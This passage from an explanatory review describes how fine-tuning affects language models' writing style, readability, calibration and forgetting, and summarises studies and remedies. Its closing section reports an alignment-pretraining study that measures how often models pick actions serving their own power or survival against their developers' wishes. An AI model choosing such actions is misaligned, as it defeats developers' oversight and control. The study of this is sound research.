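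The base and SFT models were also prompted differently. The base model was given only the story so far, while the tuned models were given an instruction to continue it, in a chat template. Li and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by giving the base model the same instruction as plain text. On a matched set of *New Yorker* stories, its unevenness rose from 0.093 to 0.100, almost the human level of 0.101, while the finished model scored 0.079. The prompt therefore can't explain the drop after tuning, and if anything, the bare prompt understated the base model's unevenness.

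The emotion results are less one-sided. The base model was melodramatic, with more than twice as much conflict as the human authors, and tuning made its narration more neutral. Li and colleagues say that tuning overcorrected, leaving all three measures further from the human level than in the base model, but their figures show this only for neutral sentences, and only by about one percentage point. Conflict was 27 points above the human level in the base model and 12 points below it in the finished model. The SFT model came closest to the human authors on conflict and surprise combined, with 36.6% to their 41.0%, and DPO then made its stories less emotional.

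Tuning seems to change writing in the same direction across models. Li and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on all three collections. In all nine comparisons, the tuned version's writing had less conflict and surprise. Unevenness also fell each time, though only slightly for Gemma in two of the collections.

To compare style, the team measured how much endings differed from one story to the next, using embeddings that ignore subject matter. On *New Yorker* stories, the base model's endings varied six times as much as the human ones, the SFT model's 0.84 times as much, and the finished model's about half as much. The base model's figure is inflated because its endings were short, averaging 12 sentences compared with 56 for the human ones. With the number of sentences held equal, the base model's endings varied 2.5 times as much as the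 human ones, and the finished model's 0.29 times as much.

The prompt matters much more here than it did for unevenness. Adding an instruction to write a story ending cut the base model's variation on the matched *New Yorker* stories from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70. SFT lowered it to 0.52 and DPO to 0.34. Much of the apparent loss at SFT therefore came from the instruction, similar to the effect of an assistant's opening line on metaphors. The loss at DPO can't come from the prompt, because the SFT and DPO models received the same one.

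After tuning, the model wrote in nearly the same style whatever it was continuing. On the team's scale of stylistic distance, the human collections were up to 0.61 apart, but the tuned model's endings for them were at most 0.01 apart. That style was closer to the amateur stories than to *The New Yorker*. Tuning therefore brought the model's writing closer to the workshop stories, cutting the distance from 0.088 to 0.018, and moved it further from *The New Yorker*, raising the distance from 0.245 to 0.516.

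No readers took part in this study, and Li and colleagues make no claim about the quality of the writing. Nobody knows whether a reader would notice unevenness falling from 0.104 to 0.081. An editor might prefer the finished model's restraint to the base model's constant conflict.

The measures don't cover plot either. Research from the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind found that AI stories over-explain their themes and favour tidy plots with a single thread, according to 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*. The research compared AI stories with human writers' stories, so it shows that the AI plots are simpler but not whether tuning made them so.

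### Constructions that slow readers

Flat prose can still be easy to read. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, tested the separate complaint that recent models write sentences that are hard to follow. They collected chats, coding sessions and essays from 14 models and counted constructions that earlier experiments had linked to slower or more effortful reading:

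- nouns used as verbs, such as "calendar it"
- lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need a person or animal, such as "the function swallows the error"
- three or more nouns in a row, such as "school phone policy"
- relative clauses without "that", such as "the job you hate"
- long distances between words that belong together grammatically
- pairs of words that rarely or never occur together in ordinary text

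Nine of the models were at or near the frontier in 2026, including four Claude and three GPT-5.6 models. Compared with human writing, all nine used rare word sequences more often and had more inanimate subjects with such verbs. Most also had longer distances, more stacked nouns and, in conversation, more relative clauses without "that".

Good human comparisons were hard to find, so Clark and colleagues had to compare the chats with film and television subtitles, and the essays with highly rated work by American school students. They therefore also compared each sentence with a version that a program had translated into Japanese and back. This roughly preserves the meaning but changes the wording, so if a construction is rarer in the translated versions, the model could have expressed the same meaning without it.

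Almost all the frontier models' text had fewer rare word pairs after translation, and most of it also had fewer nouns used as verbs and fewer inanimate grammatical subjects. These drops were smaller in the essays than in the longer chats and coding sessions. A translation program would probably smooth out unusual wording in anyone's writing, so a drop alone doesn't show that a model writes badly. The differences between models are more informative, because the same program translated all their text.

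In the 7B Olmo 3 family, the effects were small or absent for the base model, larger for Instruct, and largest for Think, whose results resembled those of the frontier models. Think and Instruct are separate lines, so this doesn't mean that damage built up in that order, but it does show that two kinds of post-training can have very different effects on the same base model. The comparison with the base model uses only 70 essays from each model, because a base model can't hold a chat.

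Newer models can write more clearly than their predecessors. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 measures of reading difficulty, and on eight of those the margins of error did not overlap. Clark and colleagues don't know what Anthropic changed, but the improvement is evidence against the idea that more capable models must be harder to read.

### A reward for brevity

Clark and colleagues suspect that compressed prose comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. A program that checks answers gives the same reward whether or not a person could follow the explanation, and a length limit encourages brevity. Training on human preferences is a less likely cause, since it tends to make responses longer.

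To test part of this idea, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, to turn structured descriptions of events into single English sentences. A correct sentence earned one point, minus a penalty $\lambda$ for each token. The model could phrase most events in a shorter or a longer way, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong", and both counted as correct. The prompt contained no instruction to be brief.

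According to the exact solution of the RLHF objective, saving $\Delta$ tokens raises the short variant's reward by $\lambda\Delta$, which multiplies its odds against the long variant by $e^{\lambda\Delta/\beta}$. If the two variants start out equally likely and differ by one token, a penalty of 0.01 per token should raise the short variant's probability to only 56% at the experiment's β of 0.04, while a penalty of 0.1 should raise it to 92%. Without a KL penalty, only the length of training limits the shift.

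The results fit this pattern. With the KL penalty, the model's preference for short variants grew gradually as the length penalty increased. Without it, even the smallest length penalty made the model drop the optional "that" more than 98% of the time, whereas people tend to keep the word when what follows is hard to predict. With neither penalty, different runs chose the short variant anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, much as GX-Chen and colleagues' model settled on one of two equally rewarded numbers.

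The habit also spread to similar phrases that the tuning had not covered, such as "sure that" and "so that". But only one of four unrelated constructions changed, from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof", and only without a KL penalty.

The experiment shows that a length penalty can unintentionally change a model's grammar, but it doesn't show that this is why frontier models are hard to read. The short variants are all normal English, and "gave his wife a gift" is no harder to read than "gave a gift to his wife". The team didn't test whether the penalty produces stacked nouns or phrases like "calendar it", and no readers judged the sentences. The weak transfer also makes it less clear that a penalty on mathematical working would change a model's prose in chat, although a large model trained for much longer might generalise further.

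### OpenAI's explanation for GPT-5.2

In January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a simpler explanation for the poor writing of GPT-5.2, which users had complained was harder to read than the older GPT-4.5. He told developers, "I think we just screwed that up," according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had "limited bandwidth" and had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering.

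Wilkins asks in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT* whether skill in one area will start to come at the expense of others. Altman's statement doesn't imply that it will. If OpenAI's staff had too little time to collect good writing and test for it, more time would fix the problem without making the model worse at code. If the conflict were inside the model, improving its prose would reduce its coding ability however many people worked on it.

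Altman clearly meant the first of these. In the same talk, he predicted that later GPT-5 models would write better than GPT-4.5 and said that even models built for coding should write well. A chief executive has an obvious reason to describe a fault as temporary, but other evidence also suggests that it is. Opus 5.5 became easier to read than Opus 5, and training on a mixture of tasks kept Olmo 3's chat scores from dropping during reinforcement learning.

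A direct test would give two copies of one checkpoint the same training in code. One copy would also be rewarded for good writing, using extra compute so that its code training wasn't reduced. If that copy ended up worse at code than the other, the two goals would conflict inside the model. Clark and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 but not GPT-5.2 or GPT-4.5, so their results can't show whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise.

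### What readers prefer

Readers often like tuned models' writing. A judge model almost always preferred the tuned Olmo models' stories to the base model's, and readers in West and Potts' poetry contest found tuned models' poems the most pleasant. Those comparisons were only between models, but *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared models with skilled human writers.

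Twenty-eight writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. All worked from the same instructions, with 20 sample excerpts and a detailed description of the required content. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

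The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers judged pairs of passages without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage. The percentages for prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios Chakrabarty and colleagues report.

| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
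| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |

When the models were only prompted, the trained writers clearly preferred human work, while general readers thought the AI passages slightly better written. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), lay readers explained such choices mostly in terms of flow, clarity and organisation, while experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives and devices such as imagery.

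General readers also hardly agreed with one another about quality. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on the prompted passages was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the trained writers. A developer who trained on such judgements would get a noisy signal that favours smooth prose, and typicality bias would push the model further in that direction.

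The fine-tuning results are the strongest evidence against the idea that tuning has to make writing worse. GPT-4o had already been through OpenAI's post-training, and further training on different text made its prose good enough for experts to prefer. It also removed most traces of the assistant's style: a commercial AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning cost a median of only $81 per author, and results were no better for authors with more text to train on. This suggests that the model could already produce most of this style, and that a little fine-tuning was enough to make it do so.

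The task suited the models in some ways. The instructions supplied the content of each passage, so nobody had to invent a plot, and 450 words leave little room for a story to become monotonous. The human writers were also imitating someone else, which may not show them at their best. We can learn a lot from the results about sentences and voice, but very little about the flatness that Li and colleagues measured.

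### Whether the problem is overexposure

Some of the irritation with AI prose may come from seeing too much of it. Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* argues that AI takes simple techniques that work and repeats them until readers are sick of them. Its example is the pattern "It's not X — it's Y", which it calls "a great writing technique, used in moderation".

This would help to explain why people complain about AI writing in everyday use but may prefer it in blind tests. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones. Readers have no reason to object to "tapestry" in a single passage, but they soon will if they read GPT-4o's writing every day and find the word in nearly a quarter of it. The trained writers also tended to like passages less when a detector scored them as more obviously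 AI, while general readers didn't mind them. The writers may have read more AI text, or they may have higher standards.

Chakrabarty's *AI-slop, GrantaGate and Bad Writing* instead blames the quality of the training text, saying that AI writes poorly because it has absorbed too much jargon from fan fiction. Reinhart and colleagues' results make it unlikely that the pre-training text is the whole cause, since the Llama base models' word choice was close to that of people. Even if fan fiction is the source, tuning would have had to strengthen its influence on the models' writing.

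Overexposure and poor quality are also hard to separate completely. If a model uses the same good technique in every response, each response may deserve its high rating, but the lack of variety is still a fault for anyone who reads many of them. Researchers can't detect this fault from ratings of single passages. They could have people read dozens of passages by one model, or dozens by different human authors, and compare how each group's ratings change from start to end.

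The constructions that Clark and colleagues counted need a different explanation, because a stack of nouns can slow someone who has never read AI text. The researchers suggest that people may get used to such sentences. Familiarity could then make some AI prose easier to read while making the stock phrases more annoying.

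## Whether the losses can be undone or avoided

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on an author's books cheaply removed most of the assistant's style, so at least one effect of tuning is easy to reverse. Other methods need no new training text. Some change only the prompt, while others mix the base model's weights with the tuned model's or use the base model to generate some of the words. Unlike changing the prompt, using the base model can restore an ability that the tuned model has lost completely.

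### Mixing the weights from before and after tuning

A base model and its tuned version have the same arrangement of weights, so a developer can average them:

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\mathrm{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\mathrm{tuned}}$$

If λ is 0.4, a weight that was 0.10 before tuning and 0.20 afterward becomes 0.14 in the blend. Lin and colleagues had used such a blend to recover some reading comprehension and translation ability. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, applied the idea to calibration, using Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with up to 27 billion weights. Their main results come from blends along an arc between the two sets of weights, but the straight-line blend described above gave nearly the same scores.

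Tuning badly damaged calibration in seven Gemma and Qwen models. On MMLU-Pro, their calibration error was at most 0.07 before tuning and at least 0.33 after it. On GPQA, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%, while their accuracy changed little.

The table shows what mixing did to Gemma 3 12B. ToxiGen measures how well a model avoids toxic text, and higher scores are safer.

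| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro calibration error | IFEval | Hardest MATH problems | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.024 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.219 | 40.7 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.352 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |

With λ at 0.4, the mixture was more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either of the models it combined, and it removed about three-fifths of the calibration error that tuning had added. But it followed instructions little more than half as well as the tuned model. With λ at 0.9, the mixture was barely worse at following instructions and mathematics, and it still removed a fifth of the added calibration error, but its ToxiGen score fell by 28 points.

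No value of λ works for every model. For Gemma 3 27B, a λ of 0.8 raised MMLU-Pro accuracy from the tuned model's 47.8% to 50.6% and lowered IFEval only from 80.6% to 75.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, even a λ of 0.9 cut IFEval from 73.0% to 39.2%.

Hu and colleagues argue that no mixture is less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download. Their ToxiGen scores for Qwen2.5 7B don't quite support this, since the base model scored 60.3 and the mixtures scored between 57.8 and 59.3. For a developer replacing an assistant, the tuned model is the more relevant comparison, and it scored 82.8.

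The mixtures also did better on some tasks that depend on a range of answers. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of people's answers in behavioural studies, the base model scored 7.7, the tuned model 18.2 and the best mixture 20.4. The researchers suggest that tuning makes a model overconfident and that moving part of the way back to the base model reduces this, but they have no formal theory of why a mixture can outperform both of the models it combines. Moving further in the direction of tuning severely hurt performance. With λ at 2, Gemma 3 12B scored 10% on IFEval and under 1% on the hardest MATH problems.

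Mixing needs no training and can run without a GPU, but it requires both sets of weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. Temperature scaling is a simpler remedy for overconfidence. It shrinks all of a model's confidence scores by the same rule. It needs labelled examples from each task, and it can't improve accuracy because it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged.

### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

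Verbalized sampling changes only the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. A program then picks one joke at random, weighted by those probabilities. If the first joke is given a probability of 35%, the user sees it about a third of the time, even if the model would nearly always produce it when asked for one joke.

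Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed the method to remedy typicality bias. It works on closed models, but the model has to write five answers for the user to read one, which takes a lot of computation if the answers are stories.

The request for probabilities in verbalized sampling may not contribute much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with asking a model for all the answers it could give. It used questions with many possible answers and measured the percentage of those answers that appeared in lists of up to 100 answers.

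| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for all answers | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| The same request, with probabilities | 93.8 | 87.2 |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 89.3 | 77.6 |

Most of the added variety probably comes from writing the answers as a list, because a model is unlikely to repeat an answer that is already on the list. These figures compare different ways of asking for a list, so they don't measure the gain over ordinary sampling. Results for short factual answers are also a poor guide to stories, because the stories on a list could differ in their details but share a plot.

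### Combining a base and a tuned model

In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) let two models write one response together. They first sampled ten responses to each of several open-ended requests. The base version of Llama 3 8B averaged 8.1 distinct responses and the tuned version 2.6, but a reward model scored the tuned version's quality at 7.6 and the base version's at 1.3.

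Their method, BACo, chooses either the base model or the tuned model to write each word. The base model writes the word if its most probable next token has a probability below a chosen threshold, because many continuations are then plausible. The tuned model writes the other words and handles punctuation and formatting. In a response recommending a holiday, for example, the base model might choose "Grand" and the tuned model would add "Canyon". Raising the threshold makes the base model write more of the words.

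BACo, which pairs a base model with a tuned one, improved a combined measure of variety and quality by 21.3% over the best alternatives that also required no training. Four expert annotators gave its responses an average quality of 4.04 out of 5 on one set of requests, compared with 2.83 for the tuned model, and 3.83 on a second set, compared with 3.44. They found its responses more creative for 80% of the prompts in the first set and 62% in the second. Pairing two tuned models in the same way gave almost no improvement, so the base model was essential.

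The largest test used Llama 3.1 70B and requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. At equal quality, Wang and colleagues counted 15% of BACo's responses as genuinely varied, compared with 8% for the better of two ordinary sampling methods. Most of BACo's responses were still alike, and high thresholds made responses end too early.

Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) point out in *CreativeInstruct* that BACo needs twice the computing and that developers don't always release the base model. BACo also did much less well in their tests on stories. By one embedding measure, its stories were less varied than the tuned model's for Llama 3.1 8B (0.255 compared with 0.309) and Qwen3 8B (0.265 compared with 0.399), but more varied for Qwen2.5 7B.

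Sahu and colleagues instead used BACo to produce 12,000 training examples. They marked the passages that came from the base model and trained the tuned model on the examples, so that one model learned when to switch styles. Llama 3.1 8B's variety score rose to 0.458. In the human evaluation overall, annotators found the new stories more creative than the tuned models' in 70% of comparisons. Some quality scores fell, however. The Llama model's stories dropped from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5 for relevance to the prompt, and those of Qwen3 32B, the joint largest model, dropped from 7.4 to 6.3 out of 10 for writing quality.

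More variety can also help later training. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen3 8B's MATH score by about five points more when training started from the CreativeInstruct version. This may be because, as *PRISM* (2026) explains, the model learns little from the rewards if every sampled response is a variant of the same solution. PRISM's method also trains the model to produce varied responses on demand.

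### What a recovery proves about erasure

Of these methods, verbalized sampling gives the clearest evidence that answers were suppressed rather than lost. It changes the prompt but not the weights, so the model must already have been able to produce any answer that the new prompt brings out. The model could still have lost other answers that don't appear.

Mixing weights and combining models don't show that a tuned model has kept an ability, because both reintroduce the base model. If tuning had erased all of a model's French, BACo could still produce French words because the base model would write them, and a mixture might regain some French from the base model's weights. Mixing at λ = 0.9 changes the tuned model fairly little, but the direction of that change comes from the base model.

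These methods are more useful for testing whether a loss is unavoidable. If a mixture follows instructions almost as well as the tuned model and is better calibrated, some of the calibration loss was avoidable. The Gemma results support the conclusion that part of the loss was avoidable, but they don't show that a model can match both the base model's calibration and the tuned model's behaviour, because no mixture came close to doing so.

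Restoring an ability by retraining also doesn't show whether the earlier tuning had erased it or only hidden it. CreativeInstruct's examples contain the base model's writing, so they may have taught the tuned model variety again instead of bringing back variety it still had. Researchers could compare how quickly the tuned model relearns an ability with how quickly a similar model learns it for the first time. Much faster relearning would suggest that some of the ability had survived.

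### Why training on a model's own outputs forgets less

Preventing a loss is safer than repairing it, since a repair can also bring back unsafe behaviour. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets when it learns the same task by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and using software tools. For mathematics and science, stronger models wrote the responses used in supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning used the model's own responses, rewarded only success and had no KL penalty.

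The team trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best results at each level of performance on the new task. As models improved on that task, their scores on six unrelated tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised tuning, most sharply in the mathematics experiment. Supervised tuning on the science questions caused the same kind of loss in models with 7 and 14 billion weights, so greater size didn't prevent it.

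Forgetting depended mainly on how far the output probabilities had moved on the new task. If $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\pi$ the model after it, the measure is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

A curve fitted to the KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a much smaller network that allowed cleaner tests. No measure of how much the weights had changed accounted for more than 58% in the small network. A developer can calculate the KL divergence during training without any data from the old tasks.

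The small network classified images of digits and of clothes. The team trained it further on the digits, counting any even label as correct for an even digit, and checked how much it forgot about clothes. Suppose the network originally labels a picture of a 4 as "4" 30% of the time, "8" 20%, "0" 10%, and gives odd labels the other 40%. Reinforcement learning can remove the odd labels and keep the proportions of the rest, which become 50%, 33% and 17%. Supervised tuning might teach the network to label every even digit "0", which also counts as correct but is much further from its original behavior.

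Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the fully correct solution closest to the original model, as measured by the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. To get every answer right, the model has to put all its probability on correct answers. If these originally had a total probability of $p$, keeping their relative proportions gives a divergence of $-\log p$, and any other mixture gives more. In the example, this is about 0.51, compared with 2.30 for always answering "0".

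Forgetting can be limited without reinforcement learning. When the team labelled the digits in the proportions closest to the network's original ones, supervised tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In the science experiment, training Qwen2.5-3B only on its own correct responses, without penalising wrong ones, also caused little forgetting. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding that safety training does less damage when a model first restates the responses in its own words.

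The link between KL divergence and forgetting is less reliable as a general law. The researchers tested reinforcement learning on language models at only 3 billion weights, and they don't know why larger shifts disrupt old skills. Harmon and colleagues found little difference between supervised and reinforcement training in the reasoning models they compared. Olmo 3 lost six points of factual recall during reinforcement learning, so training on a model's own outputs doesn't protect everything. This kind of training also takes a lot of computation (the team sampled 64 responses to each prompt), and it can't teach a model a task it never succeeds at.

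### Four ways to limit forgetting

Developers often need to train on responses from other sources, and several methods are meant to limit the resulting losses. The table lists each method's main drawbacks and the largest language model used in the experiments described here.

| Method | Main cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying pre-training text | More computing, and a mixing ratio to tune | 175 billion weights |
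| Selecting preference data | One pass of the starting model over the data | 8 billion |
| Orthogonal updates | Regular extra calculations on general data | 8 billion |
| Proximal fine-tuning | More training steps | 8 billion |

**Replay** means continuing to train on old material alongside the new. Mixing pre-training data into InstructGPT's later training protected most of its test scores, and Wu and colleagues' mixture of tasks helped preserve faithfulness. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that replay reduces losses but object to the resources it uses and the trial and error needed to set the mixture. Outsiders who tune an open model often can't replay its original training data, because few developers publish it.

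**Selecting preference data** assumes that some examples do more damage than others. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, ranked pairs for DPO by three features: the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses, how closely the wording resembles general test material, and the gap between the average log-probabilities per token that the starting model gives the two responses. If the model already strongly favours the chosen response, it has little to learn from the pair, and if it strongly favours the rejected one, training has to change it a lot.

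To test each feature, the team split the data into five equal parts and trained a model on each. Training on the part with the least risky probability gaps lowered the average score on five general tests by 0.1 points, while training on the riskiest part lowered it by 3.5. Length differences also affected forgetting. Similar wording made the model learn the preferences less well. It did not consistently increase forgetting, although the paper's theory suggests that it should.

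The resulting method, BALIGN, keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest combined risk. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with data about harmlessness, in percentage points:

| Training data | Average general score lost | Gain in preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| Random 5% | 1.1 | 7.0 |
| BALIGN's 5% | 0.9 | 10.8 |

A random 5% gave nearly all the protection, so the lower loss came mostly from training on less data. BALIGN's advantage was that the model learned more from the same number of examples. Even then, the model gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one in only 56% of test pairs. That figure may partly reflect length, because longer responses tend to have a lower total probability. Kim and colleagues didn't include replay in their main comparison.

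**Orthogonal updates** remove the part of each training step that would affect chosen general abilities. If $g$ is the gradient for safety, and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the gradients for those abilities, the method uses

$$\tilde{g} = g - U U^\top g$$

For example, if $g$ is $(3, 4)$ and the general abilities depend on the direction $(1, 0)$, the update becomes $(0, 4)$. SAVeR² removes only the part of an update that conflicts with reasoning, but this method also removes any part that would have helped. It recalculates the directions periodically because they change during training.

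When Sun and colleagues applied the method to SFT followed by DPO, the average gain on their tests rose from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. These averages combine safety with general abilities, so they don't show how much general ability the method preserved. Its mathematical guarantee has the same limits as SAVeR²'s.

**Proximal supervised fine-tuning** limits how quickly a model can adopt each word of the example responses. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, adapted a common technique from reinforcement learning. For each token in an example, let $r$ be its current probability divided by its probability in a recent copy of the model. Training maximises the average of

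$$\min\left(r,\; \mathrm{clip}(r,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\right)$$

where the clip function keeps $r$ within the stated range. With ε at 0.28, a token gives no further push once its probability has risen by 28%. The copy is then updated, and the probability can rise again. A token that starts at 1% would need about 16 such rounds to reach 50%, so unfamiliar wording has less influence on the weights than in ordinary tuning.

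The team trained two models on long mathematical solutions. In one version, a warm-up phase of ordinary tuning came first.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 73.9 | 20.1 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary SFT | 48.0 | 54.4 | 36.8 | 33.5 |
| Proximal | 47.0 | 73.0 | 35.9 | 69.8 |
| Warm-up, then proximal | 48.2 | 55.1 | 38.4 | 33.1 |

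Proximal tuning kept most of the ability to follow instructions but lowered mathematics scores by about one point. For Qwen, the best version took 1,300 steps instead of 700. The warm-up removed the small loss in mathematics but also the protection of instruction following. After further reinforcement learning, the Qwen model that had started with proximal tuning without a warm-up was ahead in both mathematics and instruction following. Zhu and colleagues limited IFEval responses to 4,096 tokens, so some of the apparent loss after ordinary tuning may come from long working being cut off.

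Adding a KL penalty to ordinary tuning barely helped, with IFEval scores of 55.4 for Qwen and 34.2 for Llama. The penalty may have been the wrong strength, but InstructGPT's stronger penalty also did not restore lost scores. Shenfeld and colleagues' results therefore don't mean that a developer can prevent forgetting just by adding a KL term.

### Moving the aims of tuning into pre-training

Developers could build some of the desired behaviour into a base model from the start, instead of protecting the model from tuning. Korbak and colleagues (2023) incorporated human preferences into pre-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed how the training text described AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. For one model, about 1% of the training data was synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations.

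Each test question described a situation with two possible actions, one of which served the AI's own power or survival against its developers' wishes. The ordinary base model chose that action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. About 2,800 of those documents were written for each question and described similar situations, so the model's training material closely matched this test. However, the rate also fell on separate questions with no matching documents, from 40% to 6%. Removing most text about AI helped less, lowering the rate to 31% on the first set of questions and 22% on the second.

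Much of the difference remained after tuning. After the same SFT and DPO, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the added documents. The models chose between two written options, so the results don't show how either would act during a long task.

The added documents lowered the average score on seven common benchmarks by up to four percentage points. Pre-training for good behaviour can therefore also have an alignment tax, although Tice and colleagues call it minimal. Most of the benefit remained when they added the documents only in the last 10% of base training, so a developer could try the method without training a model from scratch.

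Later training can still weaken what the documents taught. In some settings, the model trained on the added documents became slightly more misaligned after SFT and DPO. The researchers attribute this to tuning data that mostly covered harmful requests from users and included little about deception or power-seeking by an AI. Pre-training on stories of badly behaved AI raised the base model's misalignment from 45% to 51%, but after tuning, that model was less misaligned than the ordinary one.
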